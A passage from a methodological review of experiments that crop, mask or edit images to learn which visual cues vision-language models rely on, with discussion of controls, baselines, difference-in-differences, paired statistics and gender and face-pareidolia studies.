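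The wrong-object version both hides the right object and shows a misleading one. The random rectangle helps separate these effects. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33.0% with the right object, 17.0% with a random rectangle and 11.1% with the wrong object, so most of its drop could come from hiding the right object. All 12 models did worse with the wrong object than with the rectangle, which suggests that the wrong object also misled them. However, a random rectangle may include part of the right object, which could explain some of the difference.

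Six models did reliably better with the object alone than with a random rectangle, by up to 15.7 points. Meivar and colleagues associate this result with the larger models, but in their own figures the six include the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The rectangle matches the object's area but not its outline, so the advantage could come from the object's shape as well as its surface.

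Adding the ring helped five models, all among the smaller ones, by up to 6.7 points. None of the five had done reliably better with the object than with the rectangle. Removing the whole background had mixed effects. Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly better with the object alone than with the full photograph, while Qwen3.5-397B lost almost seven points and fell just below its score with no image. The fill may have caused part of that loss, since a grey canvas strongly affected this model.

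Meivar and colleagues also tested apparent size by enlarging the isolated object to 1.4 times its width or shrinking it to 0.6 times. A model that relied on apparent size would give estimates 2.33 times as large for the enlarged version as for the shrunken one, and none did. Enlarging the object left the typical estimate unchanged in all 12 models. Shrinking it lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 6.1 points in five models, although only Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-OneVision consistently gave smaller estimates. Changing the scale can therefore reduce accuracy even when a model does not use scale as a cue.

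The researchers tested perspective by bending the straight lines in the full photographs outwards or inwards, as some camera lenses do. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B did reliably worse with both distortions, losing 3.5 and 5.3 points. Eight models showed no reliable change with either.

Finally, they trained three models on the second set of questions and repeated the tests on the 70 scenes. Accuracy on the full photographs rose by 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 9.9 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before training, LLaVA-v1.6 was slightly more accurate without the image than with it, but after training the image raised its accuracy by 7.9 points. None of the three began to use perspective or apparent size. Only the tests on altered images could show that the models had become more accurate without learning to use the geometry of the scene.

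### Scoring changes in free descriptions

A size estimate is easy to score because it is a number, but a description in the model's own words is harder because two descriptions can use different wording and mean the same thing. One solution is to convert each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings using cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b*, this is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

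Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, used this method to compare nine models, released between 2017 and 2025, with people. They took 100 everyday pictures from the MS-COCO collection and 100 film scenes of complex social behaviour. They made three versions of each picture, with a soft-edged black mask covering a different part, about a third of the image, in each version. Sixty people described these images, 20 for each mask position, and no one saw the same picture twice.

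Each description of a masked picture was compared with a reference description of the unmasked one. For people, the reference was the best of 20 descriptions, as chosen by a separate group of 50 people. For each model, it was the model's own description. The less similar a description was to its reference, the more the covered region had mattered. In one film scene, people flee a burning town while a woman looks back. Both the human description and Gemini's mentioned the woman but not the fire when the mask was in one position, and the fire but not the woman when it was in another.

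Each picture had three similarity scores for the people and three for each model. Murlidaran and Eckstein correlated the two sets and recorded a "spatial dependence error" if the correlation was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people. The newest models made few errors of other kinds, such as missing or inventing objects, but they still sometimes relied on different regions than people did. Since a correlation based on three scores is unstable, the error rate over many pictures is more informative than the result for any single picture.

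The choice of reference can also distort the comparison. In *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, an earlier version of the study, Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021) masked 46 film scenes and scored the descriptions with BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word. The average similarity to descriptions of the unmasked scenes was 0.42 for OSCAR, a captioning model, and 0.27 for people. They concluded that masks affected OSCAR less. But they compared OSCAR's descriptions with its own, and each person's with other people's. Even without masks, the similarity between people's descriptions was only 0.36, so masking lowered it by about 0.09. OSCAR would have scored 1 if it had repeated its original caption, so masking may have affected it more than it affected people.

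A crop test can avoid this mistake by collecting several answers to the unaltered image and measuring how much they differ. Similarity scores can also obscure a change in recognised identity, because two long descriptions of a kitchen may be very similar even if one calls the man a chef and the other a waiter. The researcher should therefore check separately whether each description still makes the claim under test.

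### Telling a model to ignore a cue

Sending the original photograph and telling the model to ignore the jacket would be simpler than editing the image. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) compared instructing and editing in a similar way, using blur. He took greyscale photographs of objects and either blurred them, or left them sharp and told the model that it had poor eyesight. For one level of blur, the prompt gave the model's visual acuity as 20/165, meaning that it would need to be 20 feet away to see what a typical person sees from 165 feet. He tested 14 models at eight levels of blur, with 160 photographs at each level.

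Blurring the photographs lowered accuracy in every model, and in seven models accuracy fell as much as it did in people. Describing the blur in words did not change any model's accuracy. At the strongest level of blur, people who saw the photographs could only guess, while models that had only read a description of poor eyesight still named 84% to 98% of the objects. These models reported less confidence but gave the same answers.

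Chen also found that in four open models, the probability of the correct answer was 0.94 to 0.95 with or without the description, but fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 when he blurred the photograph heavily. Probes on the hidden states of three open models identified the object equally well with and without the description. The models could follow other instructions, since telling them to name a different object changed 82% to 99% of their answers. Chen did not tell any model to ignore a cue, so the results apply to such instructions only by analogy. Still, they are a good reason to doubt that telling a model to ignore a jacket would remove the jacket's influence.

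An instruction that does change the answer is no easier to interpret. Chen tested whether models fell for optical illusions. Gemini showed 20% of the human effect when it answered as itself and 84% when he told it to answer as a young adult. Because the picture was the same, he concludes that the model recalled how people usually err. Similarly, a model told to ignore the jacket might stop saying "a chef" because it infers that the researcher expects another answer. The jacket would still be in its input, and the change would not show how much the original answer depended on it.

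Changing the image works better than naming the condition, even when the model has learned a lot about that condition. Chen tested three leading models on arranging coloured caps by hue. When he told them which form of colour blindness they had, they made the expected kind of error in 13, 37 and 44 of 60 trials. When he instead changed the colours to match what a person with that form sees, they did so in 54 to 59 trials.

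### When a crop misleads

A crop can also add a false cue by making one detail too prominent. Shen and colleagues asked a model "What is prohibited when driving on the street?" about a street scene. From the full image, the model correctly answered "speeding". When they added a crop showing a "SLOW DOWN" sign, it answered "slow down", which is what drivers are supposed to do. The model still had the full image, so it had lost no information.

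Their broader results suggest that cropping every image is not always worthwhile, though the evidence is thin. On A-OKVQA, a test that requires general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 71.4% without crops, 72.0% with a crop added to every image, and 73.1% with crops added only when its confidence in its first answer was low. They tuned the confidence threshold to get 73.1%. With a fixed threshold, the score was 72.1%, almost the same as when every image had a crop.

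A crop that replaces the full image can also remove context needed to interpret what remains. If the chef is wearing a judge's robe in a charity play, a crop that leaves out the stage removes the only sign that he is acting. A model that answers "a judge" has used the robe correctly, but it might have answered differently if given the full photograph. The crop therefore shows how the model interprets the robe alone, which may differ from how it used the robe in the full scene.

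## What can be inferred when the answer changes or stays the same

Suppose a model answers "a chef" when it sees the whole photograph. A crop then cuts off the man's head, leaving his white jacket and part of the kitchen, and the model answers "a dentist". It is tempting to conclude that the model had recognised him and that his identity, rather than the jacket, produced the first answer. That conclusion rests on four premises:

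1. The crop makes the model less likely to recognise the subject.
2. The crop keeps the visible evidence that the answer needs.
3. Nothing else that matters to the answer changes.
4. The answer changes.

If all four hold, recognition shaped the original answer. Each of them can fail, and each needs its own control.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fails if the model still recognises the man in the crop, or if it never recognised him. A recognition check on both versions tests for both problems. A model may also become more cautious about naming people in cropped pictures, so the researcher should confirm that it still names people in crops that keep the face.

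The assumption that a crop hides only a person's identity is often weak. Cropping out a chef's head removes his face, but it also removes his hat, which is a visible cue to his job. A researcher can test for this by making the same crop in photographs of chefs the model does not recognise. If the model stops answering "a chef" for them too, the loss of the hat could explain the original change, even if the model never recognised the man.

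The third premise fails if a side effect of the crop, such as the enlarged jacket, changes the answer. A matched control, such as a crop of the same size that keeps the man's head and cuts off his legs, has the same side effects but leaves him recognisable. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can spot edits to famous photographs, used a simpler control, flipping the photographs left to right, which largely preserves recognition. Flipping does not enlarge anything, so it cannot rule out an effect of scale.

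A single observation is not enough to establish the fourth premise, because a model may give different answers to the same picture. The researcher therefore has to repeat the question, use many photographs, and count changes in both directions.

The second premise would also fail if the man's face could suggest a job without identifying him, because the crop would then have removed visible evidence for the answer along with his identity. Photographs of unknown chefs help here as well, since their faces can suggest a job but not a known identity. If all four premises hold, the researcher can conclude that recognition affected the answers to these photographs, but still can't tell whether the model recalled a stored fact about the man's job or whether the jacket also affected the answers.

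### Necessary, sufficient and contributing cues

A cue is *necessary* for an answer if the model stops giving that answer when the cue is removed. It is *sufficient* if the model gives the answer from that cue alone. It *contributes* if it makes the answer more likely, which it can do without being necessary or sufficient. All three depend on the picture and the question. A jacket may be necessary in a plain studio portrait but not in a kitchen, where other cues can support the same answer.

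Removing a cue from the full picture tests whether it is necessary, while showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers make the same distinction when they alter parts of a neural network to see which ones produce an output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains it with logic gates. In an OR circuit, either of two components can produce the output, so disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a disrupted network brings the output back. In an AND circuit, the output needs both components, so disrupting either one changes it, but restoring only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also considers ADDER gates, and cues that only contribute to an answer may add together in a similar way.

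The table applies these patterns to the chef's face and jacket. The percentages are invented and give the probability of the expected answer.

| How the cues combine | Face and jacket | Jacket only | Face only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Both are needed (AND) | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each adds something | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The OR pattern fits the question "What is this man's job?" if the model can recognise the chef and he is wearing his jacket. The AND pattern fits "Is this man dressed for his own job?", because the model needs his face to work out the job and his jacket to check the clothes. Removing one cue at a time has no effect in the OR row, and showing one cue at a time has none in the AND row, so testing all four versions avoids missing an effect in either case.

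A cue that is sufficient for an answer isn't necessarily the one the model used when it saw the full image. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about model components, warning that a component that can change a behaviour isn't necessarily the mechanism behind it, since other pathways may be equally sufficient. A model that answers "a chef" from the face alone can use the man's identity, but it may still have relied on the jacket when it could see both.

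### When the answer stays the same

If the model still answers "a chef" after the researcher covers the man's face, it may have ignored the face in the original image, or it may have used the face along with another cue that was enough on its own.

A stable score can be hard to interpret. In *Seeing without Looking*, two models answered yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a picture. Deleting a random three quarters of the visual tokens lowered their accuracy by only about 3%. The paper gives three possible explanations: the tokens were redundant, a coarse impression of the scene was enough, or regularities in language supplied the answers. Language alone cannot explain the result, because accuracy fell almost to chance when the models had no image. But the encoder had mixed information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may have contained some of what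 the deleted ones showed.

A model's probabilities can reveal a change that its answer hides. For yes-or-no questions, *Seeing without Looking* uses the decision margin,

Δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no).

If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 60%, and "no" accounts for the rest, the margin falls from 4.6 to 0.4 but the answer is still "yes". When the researchers blacked out the object the question asked about, the margins shrank but mostly stayed positive, well above their level without an image. The object had therefore contributed even to answers that did not change. If a model's probabilities are not available, a researcher can estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

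Another solution is to ask a question that no single cue is enough to answer, as Meivar and colleagues did with object size. For the chef's photograph, a researcher could ask how much dinner costs at the restaurant. The kitchen, the jacket and the man's reputation may all affect the estimate, so removing any one of them is more likely to change it.

A model that uses the man's identity to estimate the price may still infer his job from his jacket, so the result of the price question may not carry over to the easier question about his job. Meivar and colleagues point out that their interventions identify which cues a model uses, but not exactly how it combines them.

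### The no-image baseline

A *no-image baseline* is a model's score when it gets the question without the picture. It measures how often the wording alone is enough to answer correctly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six sets of questions about images and videos. On average, a model's accuracy without the visual input was 70–80% of its accuracy with it. Some of the accuracy without the input comes from lucky guesses. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20%, which is a third of the score of a model that gets 60% right with the image.

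The baseline varies so much between domains that a researcher has to measure it on the questions used in the crop test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains.

A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the researcher removes it and what the model is told. Asadi and colleagues first sent GPT-5.1 the questions without mentioning that the image was missing, then told it so and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests when it was told to guess. As noted earlier, a grey canvas can lower scores more than sending no image. This difference was even greater on the larger set of size questions used by Meivar and colleagues, where Qwen3.5-397B scored 30.3% without an image and 1.2% with a grey one.

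A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one, because the wording and the picture may both indicate the answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of answers with and without the image as only a behavioural proxy for whether the model used it.

### Blank images and shuffled tiles in AgroGround

*AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) used two image controls to test what a model needed to recognise plant diseases. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and tested it on 973 photographs of plants, most showing disease and the rest showing other targets such as pests. For each photograph, the model had to choose the right name from a list of four and draw boxes around the affected areas. Recognition here means identifying a kind of disease or pest, not an individual plant. One version of the model, trained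 with such lists, chose the right name for 72.7% of the photographs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In the first control, each photograph was cut into a four-by-four grid of tiles, which were then shuffled. The model still scored 69.8%, so it did not need the overall layout. It may still use the layout when the picture is intact, since the layout and the local details could provide the same information. Shuffling also leaves each tile unchanged, so a diseased spot that fits inside a tile is still fully visible.

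The second control replaced the photograph with a uniform grey image of the same size. The model scored 34.0%, so up to nine points of its 48-point advantage over random guessing could have come from the lists of names. For example, it may have learned that some diseases are the right answer more often than others. The real photograph therefore added about 39 points to the grey-image score.

A second version of the model scored 74.7% with the real photographs but only 5.7% with the grey image. Alshehhi and colleagues had also trained this version on healthy plants, for which the right response was an empty list of boxes. It gave the same response to 85.5% of the grey images, and the scoring counted these responses as errors. About 39% of the remaining responses named the right disease, so the low score doesn't mean that the lists in the questions were useless to the model. The 39% isn't directly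 comparable with the other version's 34.0%, because it covers only the cases in which this version gave an answer. A blank-image score can therefore reflect how often a model answers as well as what it can infer from the question.

### Response bias and balanced accuracy

A third version of the model shows how misleading response bias can be. Alshehhi and colleagues had trained it only on questions that named the disease and asked where it was. When it later had to choose from four disease names, it chose the first in 88.8% of the cases where it picked a name from the list. It was right on 89.5% of the photographs when the true name came first, but on no more than 11.5% when the true name was in any other position. The order of the names was random, so its overall score was only 29.2%. If the true name had always come first, the model would have seemed very good at recognising diseases.

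Cropping can also change a model's response bias. Suppose a researcher asks "Is this person a chef?" about equal numbers of chefs and dentists. In this invented example, the model says yes to 60% of the chefs and 10% of the dentists in the full photographs, and to 80% of the chefs and 30% of the dentists in the crops. The crops make the model say yes more often to both groups, but its overall accuracy stays at 75%.

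*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on chefs + accuracy on dentists).

This is ½ × (60 + 90) = 75% for the full photographs and ½ × (80 + 70) = 75% for the crops, so the model is no better at telling chefs from dentists with the crops than with the full photographs. A model that always says yes scores 50%. Bao and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they asked models to spot edited photographs. They attributed a rise in "fake" verdicts to response bias if it came only from more mistakes on authentic pictures.

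### Comparing the losses for familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The unknown chefs used to test the second premise can also help measure the effect of recognition. *Difference in differences* compares how much accuracy the model loses on familiar subjects with how much it loses on matched unfamiliar ones:

*D* = (*F*<sub>full</sub> − *F*<sub>crop</sub>) − (*U*<sub>full</sub> − *U*<sub>crop</sub>).

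*F* is the accuracy for familiar subjects and *U* is the accuracy for unfamiliar ones. In the following invented example, the scores are for the question about the chefs' job. The model names 80% of the well-known chefs in the full photographs and none in the crops. It recognises none of the unknown chefs in either version.

| Subjects | Full photograph | Head cropped off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
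| Well-known chefs | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Unknown chefs | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The result is *D* = (90 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 20 points. The 10 points lost on the unknown chefs estimate the loss caused by removing the hat and by the crop's side effects. The additional 20 points lost on the well-known chefs estimate the loss caused by no longer recognising them.

The method comes from economics, where researchers use it to separate a policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Lesci, Meister and colleagues used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) to measure how much language models memorise. They took the change in a model's performance on texts after it had trained on them, and subtracted the change over the same period on texts it had not trained on.

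The calculation depends on an assumption called *parallel trends*. In the usual setting, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains, the treated group would have changed by the same amount as the control group if it had not received the treatment. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) states this formally for two groups and two periods. In a crop test, the two versions of the image take the place of the periods. If *Y*⁰ is the accuracy that the model would have without recognising anyone, the assumption becomes

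E(*Y*⁰<sub>full</sub> − *Y*⁰<sub>crop</sub> | familiar) = E(*Y*⁰<sub>full</sub> − *Y*⁰<sub>crop</sub> | unfamiliar).

This comparison assumes that, without recognition, the crop would reduce accuracy equally in both groups. The groups may start at different levels of accuracy, so Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption weaker than the one behind a simple comparison of two groups.

The assumption would fail if the well-known chefs had posed in tall hats and the unknown ones bareheaded, because cropping out the heads would then remove a useful cue from only one group. Matching the clothes, settings and picture quality reduces this risk. The researcher can also test a second model that recognises nobody in either group. If that model also produces a large *D*, the photographs are probably poorly matched.

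### When a low score hides the loss

A *floor effect* occurs when a score is so low that it cannot fall much further. Suppose the question about the chef's job has five options, so random guessing scores 20%. The well-known chefs appear in sharp magazine portraits and the unknown ones in dim snapshots. The model recognises none of them and relies entirely on their jackets. It scores 80% on the portraits and 30% on the snapshots. A severe crop then hides the jackets, and both scores fall to 20%, a drop of 60 points for the portraits and 10 for the snapshots.

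The formula gives *D* = (80 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 50 points, even though recognition had no effect at all. The score for the unknown chefs could fall by only 10 points before it reached the level of guessing. Rearranging the formula makes the problem clearer:

*D* = (*F*<sub>full</sub> − *U*<sub>full</sub>) − (*F*<sub>crop</sub> − *U*<sub>crop</sub>).

When both groups score at the floor after the crop, the second bracket is zero, so the result is the gap between the groups in the full photographs, including any effect of differences in picture quality. A recognition check would reveal the mistake here because the model recognises nobody. It would help much less if the model recognised some of the well-known chefs but still relied on their jackets.

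Starting scores are likely to differ, since *VLMs Need Words* found that models compared images of familiar, nameable subjects much more accurately than images of unknown ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a milder crop and an easier question, so that all four scores stay well above guessing and well below 100%. They can also measure probabilities or margins, which may keep falling after accuracy has dropped to the level of guessing.

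### Paired tests on the same images

Researchers give the model both versions of every photograph and compare its two answers, so differences in difficulty between photographs don't distort the comparison. *McNemar's test*, which Bao and colleagues used, counts only the photographs that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If *b* answers change from right to wrong and *c* change from wrong to right, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

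Suppose cropping 200 photographs lowers accuracy from 70% to 62%, a net loss of 16 correct answers. If 24 answers became wrong and eight became right, McNemar's statistic is 16² / 32 = 8, which is strong evidence of a real loss. If 66 became wrong and 50 became right, the accuracy scores are the same, but the statistic is only 16² / 116 = 2.2. In that case, cropping changed many answers without a clear overall loss.

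A *paired bootstrap* serves the same purpose and also works for a difference in differences. The researcher repeatedly draws a random sample of photographs, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the two versions each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval. If the same chef appears in several photographs, the researcher should draw chefs rather than photographs, because answers about the same person are not independent.

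Separate confidence intervals for two scores are a poor way to judge whether altering the images affected a model's score. In AgroGround, the 95% interval was 69.6–75.4% for the real photographs and 66.7–72.6% for the shuffled tiles. These intervals overlap, but shuffling may still have had an effect, because both scores come from the same photographs and separate intervals don't account for that pairing.

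### Selecting the images that the model recognised

Analysing only the photographs in which the model recognised the chef may also select the clearest photographs, even though recognition cannot affect the others. In a last invented example, a model is given 50 portraits and 50 dim snapshots of well-known chefs. It identifies their jobs only from their jackets, and is right on 90% of the portraits and 30% of the snapshots, whether or not it recognises the chef. It recognises the chef in 40 of the portraits and ten of the snapshots.

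The model gets the jobs of 39 of the 50 recognised chefs right (78%), 36 from portraits and three from snapshots. It gets 21 of the other 50 right (42%), nine from portraits and 12 from snapshots. Recognition seems to add 36 percentage points, although it has no effect on the answers.

Selection can also exaggerate the effect of a crop on recognition. If a model passes the recognition check on a random 60% of attempts, whether the photograph is full or cropped, and the researcher keeps only the photographs it recognised in full, recognition will seem to fall from 100% to 60% even though the crop had no effect.

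Asadi and colleagues faced a related problem when they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had probably kept many questions on which the models' usual guesses were wrong. It would also have removed many questions by luck, since at least one of three random guessers would be right on 49% of five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the remaining questions are useful only for comparing the models used for the filtering.

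It is safer to choose the well-known chefs before the test, for example by checking whether the model recognises them in other photographs, and then to analyse every test photograph. This makes the measured effect smaller, because the model will not recognise the chef in every photograph, but the researcher can correct for that by dividing the effect by the fall in recognition. In the earlier example, *D* was 20 points and recognition of the well-known chefs fell from 80% to zero, so the average effect was 20 / 0.8 = 25 points for each photograph in which the model stopped recognising the chef. This correction assumes that the crop's extra effect on the well-known chefs came entirely from the loss of recognition.

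## Hiding the subject and keeping the surroundings

Cropping a photograph to a chef's face tests how a model answers questions about him without his surroundings. The reverse test covers his face or whole body, leaves the kitchen in view and repeats the questions. The model might still answer that the person is a chef, that he is a man, or even that he owns a particular restaurant in Madrid.

If a no-image baseline rules out the wording of the question as the source of the answer, three explanations remain. The model may be using *remaining body cues*, since covering the man's face leaves his hair, build, posture and clothes visible. It may be relying on an *association with the setting*, having learned that people in restaurant kitchens are often chefs. Or it may have a *memory of the particular image*, so that seeing this corner of the kitchen is enough for it to recall the man who stood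 there.

Suppose a model still answers "a chef" when the researcher covers the face, but not when a large rectangle covers the whole body. It is probably relying on body cues, although the rectangle also hides some of the kitchen. If it still answers "a chef" with the rectangle in place, the researcher can put the same rectangle on photographs of other restaurant kitchens. A model that answers "a chef" for those as well is probably relying on the setting. If it gives the chef's name, and only for his own photograph, it may have memorised that photograph, or it may have recognised his restaurant and recalled who owns it. Testing a new photograph of the same kitchen helps to distinguish these two explanations.

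### Gender words in captions

Research on gender in image captions shows how this kind of test developed. A captioner trained on photographs in which most snowboarders are men may write "man" for any snowboarder, whatever the person looks like. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tried to train a captioner not to do this. Their system joined an image network to an older kind of text generator and could not take questions as input, so it was not a vision-language model in the sense used here. The researchers noticed that the people who wrote the training captions also sometimes called a snowboarder a man when nothing in the picture confirmed it.

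Burns and colleagues covered each person along the outline, using the average colour of the image, and trained the captioner to be unsure about gender in the covered version. Wherever the human caption had "man" or "woman", the training penalised the difference

|*p*(woman) − *p*(man)|,

which is zero when the captioner finds the two words equally likely. A second penalty applied to the uncovered photograph. For a picture of a woman it was roughly *p*(man) / *p*(woman), which shrinks as the captioner becomes more confident in the right word. Neither penalty stopped it from writing "person" instead.

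A captioner with ordinary training used the wrong gender word for 12.8% of the images in a test set with about three men for every woman. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, its error rate rose to 19.3%, as expected if it often defaulted to "man". The new captioner made fewer errors, and heat maps of the image regions that influenced its gender words highlighted the person more often. But the error rate does not count neutral words as errors, so a captioner can lower it by writing "person" more often. The training also used only one kind of fill, so the captioner may have learned to be cautious about flat patches rather than missing evidence.

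### What a covered person leaves behind

Making a captioner unsure about a covered person assumes that the cover hides the evidence of gender. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, tested how much evidence remains. They trained an image classifier, again not a vision-language model, to predict whether the person in a photograph was labelled "female" or "male". The labels came from captions, so they record how other people described the person. For each way of covering the image, they trained a new classifier and tested it on other photographs covered in the same way.

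The table gives the main results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "female" picture as more female than a random "male" one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person covered along the outline | 79.6% |
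| White silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Skeleton of 17 body points | 64.8% |
| The same skeleton, centred and scaled to a standard size | 58.0% |
| White rectangle on black, showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

The classifier did much better than guessing even with a rectangle covering the person. Part of its success could have come from the rectangle's size, because people labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average and people labelled male filled 13%. The rest had to come from the background. A simpler classifier, which received only a list of the objects in each photograph, scored 75.4%. Hair driers and handbags predicted "female", while skateboards and ties predicted "male".

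Scores were almost nine points higher when the cover followed the person's outline than when it was a rectangle. The outline probably explains some of that gap, since the score was 74.8% with only a bare silhouette, but the rectangle also hid more of the background.

The covers were black, and Meister and colleagues report similar results with white ones. This similarity may not carry over to vision-language models, because each classifier had trained on pictures with the same cover, whereas a vision-language model usually has not.

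The classifiers had not seen the test photographs before, so memory of particular images cannot explain the scores. Some of the associations were specific to one collection, though. When a rectangle covered the person, a classifier trained on OpenImages, another large collection, scored 63.3% on OpenImages photographs but only 57.9% on COCO.

These experiments measure how much information about gender the surroundings contain. A captioner or vision-language model trained on ordinary photographs may leave much of it unused when the person is visible.

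### Workers of unknown gender

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested four vision-language models on pictures of people at work with the face missing or hidden in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, and a person checked each picture for visible signs of gender. Because the pictures were new, the models could not have memorised them.

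Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The fourth, LLaVA-v1.6, mentioned it more often and called 80% of the delivery drivers men. All four gave an answer when asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often they chose "female" for five of the occupations, next to the share of women in the same jobs in the United States.

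| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

The answers varied with the occupation, so the models were using something in the pictures. But association with the setting cannot fully explain the answers, because a hair salon should suggest a woman. The models also seem to have defaulted to "male", and only some settings overcame that default. When asked to list the visible cues before guessing, Qwen2-VL once wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then answered "male".

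The worker's clothes and the room both change with the occupation, so the pictures do not separate their effects. To isolate one cue, Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of a single garment and kept everything else the same. They measured the effect on an internal score rather than on the model's answers. For each visual token, the score is the average of the 20 nearest entries in a list of gendered words, with each female word counted as +1 and each male word as −1. In Qwen2-VL, giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved the score's lean towards male words. The lean towards female words was more than twice as strong for nurses in pink scrubs as for nurses in blue scrubs.

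A separate experiment connected internal associations to answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues computed a direction *d* that separates female words from male words in Qwen2-VL, and removed it from the hidden state *h* of every visual token at a middle layer:

*h* → *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*.

"Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Each figure is based on 20 pictures, so the change for librarians is two answers. The drop for nurses is much harder to attribute to chance. That drop makes it plausible that a pink uniform would also change some answers, but a researcher would have to ask the model about the recoloured pictures to find out.

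### "Human" after the face has gone

A default answer can be much stronger than the one for hairdressers. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, studied photographs of objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets and wood grain. They asked models to label each face-like region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main comparison used 400 regions that people had seen as something other than a human face.

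Each region had three controls from the same photograph: a piece of background, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a flat patch of the region's average colour. A model that answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement should do so less often for all three controls. Three of the systems were vision-language models, two were versions of CLIP, and one was an image classifier that received no text. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers when the question described the categories as kinds of face.

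| System | Type | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vision-language model | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | Vision-language model | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image-text matcher | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text matcher | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
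| ViT-B/16 | Image classifier | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar results on the face-like regions, but the controls showed that LLaVA-1.5's answer depended heavily on the region's arrangement, while Qwen2-VL gave the same answer about as often without that arrangement. When asked only to describe 20 of the flat patches, Qwen2-VL reported a person in every one, and it also reported a person when it received no image.

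The wording of the categories had a large effect on the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues listed only the five category names, without describing them as kinds of face, Qwen2-VL called none of the flat patches human. When they added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 called every flat patch human. The wider definition could justify more "human" answers for an outlet, but hardly for a patch of plain colour.

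CLIP's results depended on the answer texts it was given. It has to choose the best match among five texts, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything an image could match. When Chen and colleagues used several texts per category and described "other" in concrete terms, such as a texture, the smaller CLIP model's "human" answers fell from 86.0% to 22.0% for shuffled tiles and from 31.0% to zero for flat patches.

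In the chef's photograph, a model might likewise report that a person is present even when a rectangle completely covers him. Before attributing that answer to the kitchen, a researcher should ask the model the same question about a blank image and a photograph of an empty room.

### Emotions with the face masked

When only the face is covered, the body could easily explain what the model still gets right. In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) covered the faces in photographs of people in natural settings and asked vision-language models to choose among six emotions and "neutral". They scored the answers with F1, averaged over the seven labels. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.

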